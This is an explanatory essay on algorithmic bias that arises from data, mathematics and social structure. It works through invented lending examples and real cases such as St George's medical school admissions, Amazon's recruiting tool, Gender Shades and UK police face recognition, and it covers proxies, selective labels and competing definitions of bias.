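# Algorithmic Bias That Comes from Data, Mathematics and Culture Rather than Individual Prejudice

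## What does it mean for an algorithm to be biased when nobody is prejudiced?

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically disadvantages a social group, whether or not anyone intended it. These systems rank job applicants, estimate who will repay a loan, or choose families for a social worker to visit. Abeba Birhane, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dates the academic field to the late 1990s. She links the topic's arrival in public debate to investigations such as the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 report on software that predicts which defendants will reoffend.

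Prejudiced people can build prejudiced software, but much of the research concerns cases where nobody appears to be prejudiced. *Fuck the Algorithm*, by the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025), describes how Toronto school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order of surname in the 2020/2021 school year. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. By Stinson's count from the 2000 US census, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander Americans had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white Americans. The same rule did no harm at a university exam that Stinson supervised. Nearly all of the roughly 80 students with Z surnames there were Asian, but their hall had the same desks and lighting as everyone else's.

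### From past cases to a decision

Somebody wrote the Toronto rule, whereas a predictive model gets its rule from data. A bank that wants to predict whether borrowers will repay might start with records of, say, 10,000 earlier loans. Each record holds features, which are the facts about a person that the model takes as input, such as income, years in the current job and postcode. It also holds the target, the measured quantity that the model is meant to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The target often stands in for something people care about more but cannot measure directly, such as reliability with money.

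Training also needs an objective, a numerical quantity to make as small or as large as possible. One common choice is squared error. The model gives each past borrower a score s between 0 and 1, the outcome y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and the error is (s − y)², a formula that doesn't refer to any group. Suppose ten past borrowers had identical features and eight of them repaid. Their total error is 8(1 − s)² + 2s², which is smallest at s = 0.8, the share who repaid. A model trained this way reproduces, as closely as its form allows, how often people with given features repaid in the past.

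The bank turns an applicant's score s, the estimated probability of repayment, into a decision by setting a threshold. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000, the expected gain from lending is 1,000s − 4,000(1 − s). This is positive only when s is above 0.8, so the bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.8.

This arithmetic leaves out a lot. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that a yes-or-no choice ignores other options, such as a longer loan at lower interest. It also notes that the usual ways of evaluating a model count every wrongful refusal as equally harmful, though being refused a loan for education is very different from being refused one for a vacation home.

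### Error without injustice, and injustice without error

Statisticians call an estimate biased when it misses consistently in one direction, while in ordinary speech the word is usually an accusation. In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) cover both uses by defining bias neutrally as systematic deviation from a norm, which may be statistical, moral or legal. A system can therefore meet one norm while violating another.

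Suppose the bank trained its model on loans from boom years, and every score is now five percentage points too high. The scores are statistically biased and the bank will lose money, but the error favours no group over another. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996) reserve the term "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". They exclude a clock error in American Patriot missile systems during the Gulf War because it involved no unfairness. The error grew with running time and disrupted the systems' tracking of Iraqi Scuds, and at least 28 Americans died as a result.

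Suppose a bank scores applicants using only their income, and its scores are exactly right. In each of two groups, 90% of high-income applicants and 70% of low-income applicants repay. The groups differ only in the share of their members who have high incomes.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High income: score 0.9, approved | 800 | 400 |
| Low income: score 0.7, refused | 200 | 600 |
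| Refused, but would have repaid | 140 | 420 |

These scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score repaid at the same rate in every group. The base rate, or the share of a group that actually repays, is 86% in group A and 78% in group B. The bank approves twice as many people from A. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 16% of those in A and 54% of those in B.

Whether this is an injustice depends on why the incomes differ. If employers and landlords shut group B out for generations, lending decisions based on an accurate model carry forward the effects of that exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a real example, the lower average wealth and income of Black Americans. It also describes the work of legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who calls this wrong "compounding injustice". She thinks it counts against a decision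 but other reasons can outweigh it, so her view does not require the bank to make every loan it now refuses.

### Disparity without hostility

Economists first modelled discrimination as a preference. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Gary Becker (1992) looks back on the "discrimination coefficients" he introduced in the 1950s. An employer with coefficient d treats a worker from a disliked group who earns wage w as if the worker cost w(1 + d). In a 1993 remark recorded by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, Becker observed that an employer loses by passing over a Black worker who is equally productive and cheaper. He thought that whether competition drives such employers out depends on the circumstances, and that prejudice among co-workers and customers matters more and is harder for competition to eliminate.

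A model trained only to predict repayment has no such coefficient, and some legal scholars expect algorithms to reduce discrimination for reasons of this kind. But a second line of economic theory, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow began in the early 1970s, does without the coefficient too. Their employer dislikes nobody and simply cannot observe ability. He has a noisy test score and a belief about each group's average, and his best estimate combines them:

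estimated ability = r × test score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r ranges from 0 for a worthless test to 1 for a perfect one. If r is 0.5 and the group averages are 60 and 50, two applicants who both score 70 receive estimates of 65 and 60, and the job goes to the applicant from the group with the higher average. This is statistical discrimination. If the employer's beliefs about the averages are correct, his estimates contain no systematic error. But Becker argues in his lecture that people who expect employers to think little of them have less reason to invest in education and skills, which can make the employers' belief true.

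Becker's employer and Phelps's both engage in direct discrimination, which means they treat people unequally because of their group, even when all other visible characteristics are the same. The bank in the table does not, since it treats applicants with equal incomes equally and has no record of anyone's group. Its decisions are still unequal across groups because they depend on income, which other people's decisions have shaped. This is called systemic discrimination. The two kinds have to be measured differently, because a test that changes only the name on an application would find nothing wrong at this bank.

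Economists have tended to start from an individual's purposeful choice. Sociologists are less attached to that and generally count differential treatment by race as discrimination, with or without animus or intent, according to the blog Conversable Economist in *How Economists and Sociologists See Racial Discrimination Differently* (2020). In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) looks beyond individual treatment altogether. Her example is Sandy, a single mother whose building is bought by a developer to convert into condominiums. Flats near Sandy's job cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live farther out, finds a flat, and then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She now faces homelessness, even though the agent who helped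 her had gone out of his way to be useful and the deposit was standard policy.

Young calls this structural injustice, meaning harm that results from many people acting normally within ordinary rules, where nobody can trace a particular part of the harm to a particular act. She distinguishes it from bad luck because a shortage of affordable housing is predictable and has social causes. She admits that some readers will deny that Sandy suffers an injustice, and for the rest of the lecture she assumes that Sandy does instead of proving it. A lender's model that used savings and length of residence would probably give Sandy a low score, and the score might well be accurate.

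### How bias enters a system

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems and sorted their biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design a system; their example is a loan program that marks down applicants from poor or high-crime neighbourhoods. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and design decisions. For example, the airline reservation systems Sabre and Apollo, run by American Airlines and United Airlines, showed travel agents only two to five flights per screen, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. A ranking rule that favoured journeys on a single carrier therefore seriously harmed airlines that needed a partner for part of the route. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or setting change, as when a bank installs a cash machine with lengthy written instructions in a neighbourhood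 where few people can read.

These categories can overlap. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that reported potholes so that a city could direct its repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones and so sent more reports. One could call that preexisting bias (unequal wealth), technical bias (the app needs a certain kind of phone) or emergent bias (the designers misjudged the users). Stinson prefers to ask where in the process the bias occurs, and to treat who is to blame as a separate question. Asking where the bias occurs also helps in assessing a popular view among AI researchers, which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, put in 2020 as "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The Toronto case doesn't fit this view, because the children's surnames were correct and the school boards had no error in the data to fix.

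Fazelpour and Danks also examine bias stage by stage, using the example of a model that predicts which university students will succeed. Bias can enter when the problem is specified. If "success" means first-year grades, students from minorities who face extra difficulties in that year may look weaker than they would on second-year grades. Bias can also enter through the data, for example when a survey at the counselling office misses everyone who never goes there. In modelling, someone decides which kinds of error matter most. In deployment, a university may apply the model to students quite unlike those in the records, so the same code can be biased at one university and not at another. The purpose matters too, because a university could use low scores to reject applicants or to offer students extra tutoring.

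A program can act on a stereotype that is written nowhere in its code. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson demonstrates this in *Algorithmic Bias* with a very simple method, nearest-neighbour classification. To tell skis from snowboards, a program plots known examples by length and width, then gives a new object the most common label among its five closest examples. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, the label is "snowboard". The same method can plot people by age and label them "good with computers" or "bad with computers". If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", an older newcomer will be too. The code contains only a distance calculation and a vote, with no rule about old people, yet the program sorts people as if it had one. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit".

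The data may show this pattern for several reasons. The programmer may have sampled a library on the day when teenagers were teaching care-home residents to use social media, or a prejudiced person may have done the labelling. Better methods would fix either problem. But older people in general may also be worse with computers, possibly because of how society has treated them, and then even careful sampling will reproduce the pattern. One weakness of the example is that Johnson's engineer picks age as the input because she thinks it is relevant, so the program starts from a human generalisation. Johnson replies that the program would sort people in much the same way if it used a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership without naming the group.

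### The quarrel over the word

Johnson further concludes that bias exists wherever there is induction. Any inference beyond the observed cases needs assumptions, such as a robot's assumption that light comes from above, and most of them are harmless. Machine learning researchers have long said something similar, and *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) quotes an example from 1995. In this sense every working model is biased, whether or not it is fair.

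Many people use "biased" more narrowly, to mean error or ill will. They hold that an accurate prediction of a real difference is not biased, whatever follows from it. Two philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offer arguments that support this position, although they write about fairness rather than the meaning of "biased". Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical measures that fairness requires, because a score that meant different things in different groups would treat people differently because of their group. Eva wants each group's average score to match its base rate, since he finds it unfair to rate two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The bank in the table passes both tests. It fails others, but no imperfect score can pass them all when base rates differ. The narrow usage also has a practical advantage, since a lender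 told that its model is biased will look for a mistake even when, as here, there is none.

Others call a system biased when it passes on an unjust difference. Mitchell and colleagues argue that perfectly measured crime data would be free of statistical bias but still biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect society's injustices, including how it defines crime. Accuracy about groups may also do little for individuals. The 420 reliable borrowers in group B whom the bank refuses cannot show that they differ from their low-income neighbours. Grant, another philosopher in the Stanford entry, calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Some critics find even this broad use of "bias" too mild. Birhane reports that they object to such an abstract word because it makes racism or misogyny palatable and makes the harm seem accidental.

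*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that any judgment of bias presupposes a normative baseline, and that the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition supports this. They consider it biased to mark people down for an ethnic surname, but not to refuse credit to people who persistently fail to pay their bills, because that ground is reasonable. Income is harder to classify because it is relevant to repayment but may be partly the result of past exclusion. Two people who agree on every figure in the table can therefore still disagree about whether the bank's system is biased, because they disagree about whether income is an appropriate ground.

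Their answers lead to different repairs. If a disparity comes from faulty measurement, better records will shrink it. At this bank, more records of the same kind would change nothing, because the scores are already correct. The bank could look for new features that separate the 420 low-income applicants in group B who would repay from the 180 who would default, or it could lower its threshold and accept some losses. No change to the model would alter the gap in incomes.

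## How does training data carry past inequality into a model?

The bank in the previous section had complete and accurate records, so its scores were right and the disparity came from incomes. Real records are often worse. They may show someone's decisions instead of what happened, contain few examples of some groups, describe some people less precisely than others, or omit everyone an earlier decision-maker turned away.

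### Labels that copy a past decision

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program in the hope of reducing the work of choosing whom to interview and removing inconsistencies between assessors. Franglen studied how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

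The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination, which may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament.

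A person tuned this program by hand, but the logic is the same as in machine learning. The panel's grades were the target and the program was tuned to match them, so a perfect program would have discriminated exactly as much as the panel did. *A Blot on the Profession* also says that the program added no new bias to the system. The discrimination was hard to see from the school's intake, because 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Nobody could tell from such figures whether the selection was fair without knowing who had applied.

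Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a better-known case, but the evidence is weaker because Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models drew on about 50,000 terms in résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had found that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave higher ratings for verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but could not be sure that the models would not use others in the same way.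 It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Dastin does not say what Amazon's models were trained to predict. If it was whom Amazon had hired, they may have copied recruiters' preferences, as at St George's. A shortage of women's résumés could also have produced unreliable weights for words found mainly on them. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

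### Too few examples of a group

Training minimises the total error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, t, whose best value is 40 for group A and 60 for group B. If the data contains 950 examples of A and 50 of B, and the model is trained on squared error, training minimises 950(t − 40)² + 50(t − 60)². The result is t = 41, which is close to the best value for A but far from the best value for B. A more flexible model could use a separate setting for each group, but it would have to estimate B's from only 50 examples. Other things being equal, the random error in the estimate for B would be more than four times as large as in the estimate for A.

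The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. About 80% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types together and the three darkest together.

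| Share of faces misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software was right about 93.7% of all the faces but wrong about one in five darker-skinned women. Poor photographs do not fully explain the gap, because the South African portraits had consistent lighting and pose, and Microsoft's only errors on them were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data contained too few people with faces or styles of presentation like those of the women it misclassified, but they could not check because the companies had not disclosed it.

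The companies named in *Gender Shades* had substantially narrowed the gaps in their error rates by 2019, according to a follow-up cited in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Some other gender classifiers still have large gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared three classifiers on AI-generated faces. DeepFace correctly labelled at least 98.5% of the men, but in the older of two sets of images it correctly labelled only 68.7% of the "happy" women and 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. InsightFace correctly labelled only 12.3% of the "unhappy" women in the newer set. The rates may differ for photographs of real people.

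Face recognition is a different task, in which software searches a database for other pictures of the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software in the UK's Police National Database. At a matching threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database still returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches, but the software then found 87% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people.

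Newer systems do better on the same test set. Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) earmarks this algorithm for a new national police service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a live video system and found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 55, but false alerts differed significantly at 50 and below. The test set contains only 401 volunteers. The still photographs are also generally good, so blurred security footage could give worse results.

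The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of software, and it can be contentious. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully opposed a measure to reduce the bias, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

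Adding more faces to the training data addresses only some of these face recognition errors. *FRTE Demographics*, from NIST, the US standards institute that tests such software, lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of false matches. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin, and reducing them requires better photographs.

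### Noisier information about some people

A group can be well represented in the data and still be harder to assess. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit files of 50 million Americans to test how well a widely used credit score separated mortgage applicants who later defaulted on a loan from those who did not. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen non-defaulter above a randomly chosen defaulter. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes.

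This matters because, in the previous section's formula for statistical discrimination, a lender combines an applicant's score with the group average, giving the score a weight r that falls as noise rises. Suppose both groups average 60 and the lender approves estimates above 70. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 80. If r is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, their estimates are 76 and 68, so the lender approves only the first. Noise makes good borrowers' scores weaker evidence that they will repay, which lowers their estimates towards the average. It raises weak applicants' estimates towards the average, so a lender with a cutoff of 50 would approve more of them.

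Blattner and Nelson then looked for the source of the noise. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, first fitting a separate model to each group and then giving disadvantaged groups more weight in the objective. Neither change did much to narrow the accuracy gap, so the gap did not come from the majority dominating the training. About half of it came from what the applicants' files contained. Some files were "thin", covering few loans or few years, while others showed past defaults or only one type of loan. Most of the rest of the gap was in files with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson attribute this part partly to differences in which missed payments lenders report, and partly to defaults that are inherently harder to predict.

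By one estimate, equally precise credit scores would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. This estimate is less certain than the measured gap in accuracy because it relies on an economic model of lending that assumes normally distributed noise. Earlier exclusion causes some of the noise, because people whom lenders turned away have fewer loans on file.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

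A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Computer scientists call this kind of missing outcome the selective labels problem. Blattner and Nelson got around it by checking whether refused mortgage applicants fell behind on credit cards or car loans, but they note that a common solution is to drop refused applicants from the data. The standard example of the problem is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare and hiring.

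In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, all with the same income and other recorded features. Its loan officers interviewed everyone but did not record their impressions. In each group, they judged 400 people strong, 400 fair and 200 weak. Their judgments were good, since 95% of the strong applicants, 85% of the fair and 30% of the weak would repay, a total of 780 people in each group. The officers approved strong and fair applicants from group A, but only strong applicants from group B.

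| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 780 | 780 |
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 380 |
| Score if the target is repayment, using approved loans only | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Score if the target is the officers' approval | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Score if every refusal counts as a failure to repay | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The correct score for both groups is 0.78. A model trained on the approved loans overestimates both, because the officers had screened out the weak applicants. It overestimates group B by more, because the officers applied a stricter rule to that group and approved only its best applicants. With the previous section's costs and threshold of 0.8, the bank would lend to everyone with these features and lose an average of $100 per loan. If it had money for only 1,000 loans, all of them would go to group B.

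### When bias in does not mean bias out

According to the slogan "bias in, bias out", a model trained on prejudiced decisions will share their prejudice. In the example, the group that faced the stricter rule ends up with the higher score. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that this can happen in general. For people with the same recorded features, the model's prediction has two parts:

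prediction = true average + average unrecorded advantage of those selected

A higher bar for a group raises the second part, which is 0.12 for group A and 0.17 for group B in the example. In what Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal, the more prejudiced past decision-makers were against a group, the more the model favours it.

This reversal depends on several conditions. The decision-makers must be prejudiced in Becker's sense, meaning that they judge people in both groups equally well but hold one group to a higher standard. They must also have used informative signals that the data lacks, such as the interviews. If the officers had relied only on the recorded features, approved applicants would have been no better than refused ones with the same features, and the reversal would not have occurred. Finally, outcomes must be visible only for the people selected, and the developer must train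 on those real outcomes without correcting for the selection.

Two further conditions apply. The outcome itself must be free of prejudice, which rules out, for example, performance ratings from a boss who marks one group down. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies. If it can't, greater past prejudice may move the gap between the groups in either direction.

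The model again inherits past inequality if the developer changes what it is trained to predict. A model trained to predict the officers' approvals gives group B half of group A's score, and a model that treats every refused applicant as a defaulter gives roughly the same result. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring software is often trained on past human decisions, and that some medical applications fill in missing outcomes with zeros. The slogan is therefore a reasonable warning about much hiring software, and it describes St George's exactly.

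Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police. They removed selected searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice, meaning that police search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion and so put more of them into the data. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model trained to predict contraband among the people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained to predict either of the other two targets placed more of them there.

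A model can still be unfair when reversal occurs. The theorem only compares a model trained on prejudiced selections with one trained on unprejudiced selections, and both may be inaccurate. Rambachan and Roth add that the result may change if the prejudice takes another form, such as a false stereotype about a group's ability.

### What more data can fix

More records reduce sampling error, so adding examples of an under-represented group can help. If 80% of a group repay their loans, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points when based on 50 loans and 0.6 when based on 5,000. But if people's credit files contain little information, adding more people with equally thin files would do little. The remedy is to add information about each person, such as a record of rent payments.

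More records of approved loans would not correct the bank's score for group B either. The model's estimate would converge on 0.95, but the true repayment rate is 0.78. Because the bank doesn't know whether the 600 people it refused would have repaid, its records are consistent with any repayment rate in group B from 38% to 98%.

Data from several decision-makers can narrow that range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in strictness between officers, since one may have approved the kind of applicant another refused. The range rarely closes without strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that selection was effectively random among people with the same recorded features, and that everyone had some chance of selection. The second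 assumption fails if officers refused everyone with certain recorded features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the data includes everything the decision-makers saw.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes wrong labels from missing ones. A label can be wrong even when every outcome is visible, as when a hospital uses health costs to stand in for illness or a school uses its panel's gradings to stand in for merit. Another ten years of gradings at St George's would have helped Franglen match the panel more closely, including its treatment of women and minorities.

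## Why does removing race or sex from the inputs not remove the bias?

Many developers try to prevent bias by leaving race and sex out of a model's inputs. Game-based hiring models, for example, use no demographic inputs. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, or blindness. It fails when other features carry the same information, as surname and place of birth did at St George's. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose model links one postcode to frequent defaults. If postcode correlates with ethnicity, refusing loans there harms an ethnic group, even though the bank's data don't include ethnicity. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this a redundant encoding, because other data already encode who belongs to the group.

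### How weak clues add up

One feature need not reveal much on its own. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, takes from earlier work by Weerts and colleagues a distinction between simple proxies, which are single features linked to a group, and complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to it together. The arithmetic for both comes from Bayes' rule:

new odds of membership = old odds × (share of the group with the feature ÷ share of everyone else with it)

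Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to group B, so the odds that an applicant is in group B start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that the three features below are independent of one another within each group.

| Invented figures | Group B | Group A | Ratio | Chance of being in B, from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in certain postcodes | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Attended certain schools | 45% | 15% | 3 | 75% |
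| Buys from certain shops | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |

For an applicant with all three features, the odds are 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. For an applicant with none of them, the probability is 19%. Using more features makes the guess more accurate. If 70% of group B and 30% of group A have a feature, guessing from that feature is right 70% of the time. Going by the majority of 11 such features is right 92% of the time, and with 21 it is 97%. Real features overlap in what they reveal, so the gain is usually smaller, but there can be very many of them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example of a combination that can reveal someone's gender.

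Training favours whatever combination of features reduces the error, so the model doesn't have to infer anyone's group as a separate step. The loan officers in the previous section approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B. If the features were related to approval only through their correlation with group, a model trained to predict those approvals without the group label would give an applicant with all three features a score of 0.43 and an applicant with none a score of 0.72.

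### What deletion removes

If the bank deletes postcode, the other two features still put the probability at 88%. If it also deletes schools, purchases alone put it at 71%. The bank has to delete all three to get back to 50%, but doing so also removes information that could help it tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones within each group. For example, a school may have taught useful skills, and a postcode may reflect the local job market. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* adds that developers cannot always anticipate which features will combine to approximate the missing attribute.

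Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, writes that practitioners typically remove the proxies they identify and accept less accurate predictions. Sharma proposes altering them instead. For example, the length of a credit history helps predict repayment, but a very long one shows that the borrower is old. A lender could cap the recorded length, which would hide age and keep some of its predictive value.

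To find such features, Sharma looks for any range of values that multiplies the odds of group membership by more than a chosen factor. This is fairer to small groups than a fixed probability cutoff. To reach a cutoff of 95%, a feature must multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. But the method examines features one at a time, so with a threshold of 10 it would flag none of the features in the table, although together they multiply the odds by 15.

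### What counts as a proxy?

Any useful feature may correlate slightly with race or sex, so a ban on proxies needs to define "proxy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four definitions, and the bank's use of postcodes counts as using a proxy under some but not others.

| Account | A feature is a proxy for race if | Is postcode a proxy in lending? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit | it correlates strongly with race | Yes, if segregation is strong enough |
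| Information value | it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with race | Probably not, since it also tracks income and wealth |
| Explanatory | it tracks race because of past injustice | Yes, if housing discrimination produced the pattern |
| Intention | someone chose it in order to select by race | Only if the lender had that purpose |

Statistical fit alone does not settle how strong a correlation must be, or in which direction it must run, for a variable to count as a proxy. Nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but most women did not attend one. The US Supreme Court faced a similar asymmetry in 1979, in a case about a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because non-veterans included both men and women and partly because it saw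 no evidence that the legislature had meant to exclude women.

The information-value account resembles a definition that Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve. The account is most appealing in a hypothetical case that Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, take from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. An insurer charges more to people who have visited a free website about a genetic mutation. The visits predict expensive claims because visitors are more likely to carry the mutation. A ban on using genetic information would achieve little if the insurer could use the visits instead. But few features predict only through their link to a protected trait, and under this account most of the features that matter in lending would not count as proxies.

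The explanatory account is structural, since it depends on why the feature tracks the group. For postcodes, Deborah Hellman's explanation is past housing discrimination and segregation. This captures what many people find objectionable about using postcodes. But income, schooling and credit history may track race for similar reasons, so the account could cover them too, and a lender that gave up all of them would have little left to base decisions on.

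Kassam and Marino argue that using an algorithm is racially discriminatory when it perpetuates existing racial stratification. One of their examples is car insurance priced by where people drive. Drivers who cross unsafe neighbourhoods to reach low-paid jobs pay more, which disproportionately affects Black drivers in the United States. On this view, inspecting a list of inputs isn't enough to determine whether an algorithm's use is discriminatory. The drawback is that developers must predict social consequences, which is harder than measuring a correlation.

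### When a feature is less informative for one group

A model can also disadvantage a group without any proxy. Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups can do a job, and the model's only input is whether a former employer recommends them. In group A, 90% of capable applicants and 10% of the others have a recommendation. In group B, where employers judge people less reliably, the figures are 60% and 40%. Half of each group has a recommendation, so the input doesn't help predict which group an applicant belongs to, and no test for proxies would flag it.

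A model without group labels gives a score of 0.75 to everyone with a recommendation and 0.25 to everyone else. Capable applicants then average 0.70 in group A but only 0.55 in group B, which is close to the overall average of 0.50. Adding the group label makes the model more accurate but widens the gap, with averages of 0.82 and 0.52. Capable people in group B need a feature that better identifies their ability, and neither removing nor adding the group label provides one.

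Recommendations may be slanted as well as noisy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of employers who are quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who misses work just as often. This lowers women's scores at every level, rather than pulling them towards the average as noise does.

Ordinary feature selection can create a similar problem. Developers often drop rare characteristics because there are too few examples to estimate their effect. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) argue that this loss mostly affects minority subgroups, whose relevant characteristics are the most likely to be rare. They demonstrate their method only on synthetic data, so the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

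### Why simple rules create a reason to use group membership

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study decision rules that leave out information. What they call a simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell receives the cell's average score, and at least one cell mixes people with different qualifications. Dropping variables from a model or using a short decision tree produces such a rule.

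They assume that people with identical full sets of features are equally qualified, whatever their group. The disadvantaged group, D, has fewer people with strong features than the advantaged group, A. They judge a rule by its efficiency (the average qualification of the people admitted) and its equity (the share of those people who come from D).

Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 applicants from A and 100 from D have good grades, and that 300 of the A applicants and 40 of the D applicants wrote strong essays. A strong essay counts as 1 and a weak one as 0. Without the essays, all 500 applicants get the average score of 0.68. If the college fills 40 places at random from these 500, the expected efficiency is 0.68 and the expected equity is 20%.

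The college could instead first admit the 40 applicants from D with strong essays. Efficiency rises to 1 and equity to 100%. It can fill any remaining places at random from the other 460 applicants and still do better on both measures until it has admitted all 500. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule allows an improvement of this general kind. They show that there is always a cell from which one can separate above-average people in D or below-average people in A.

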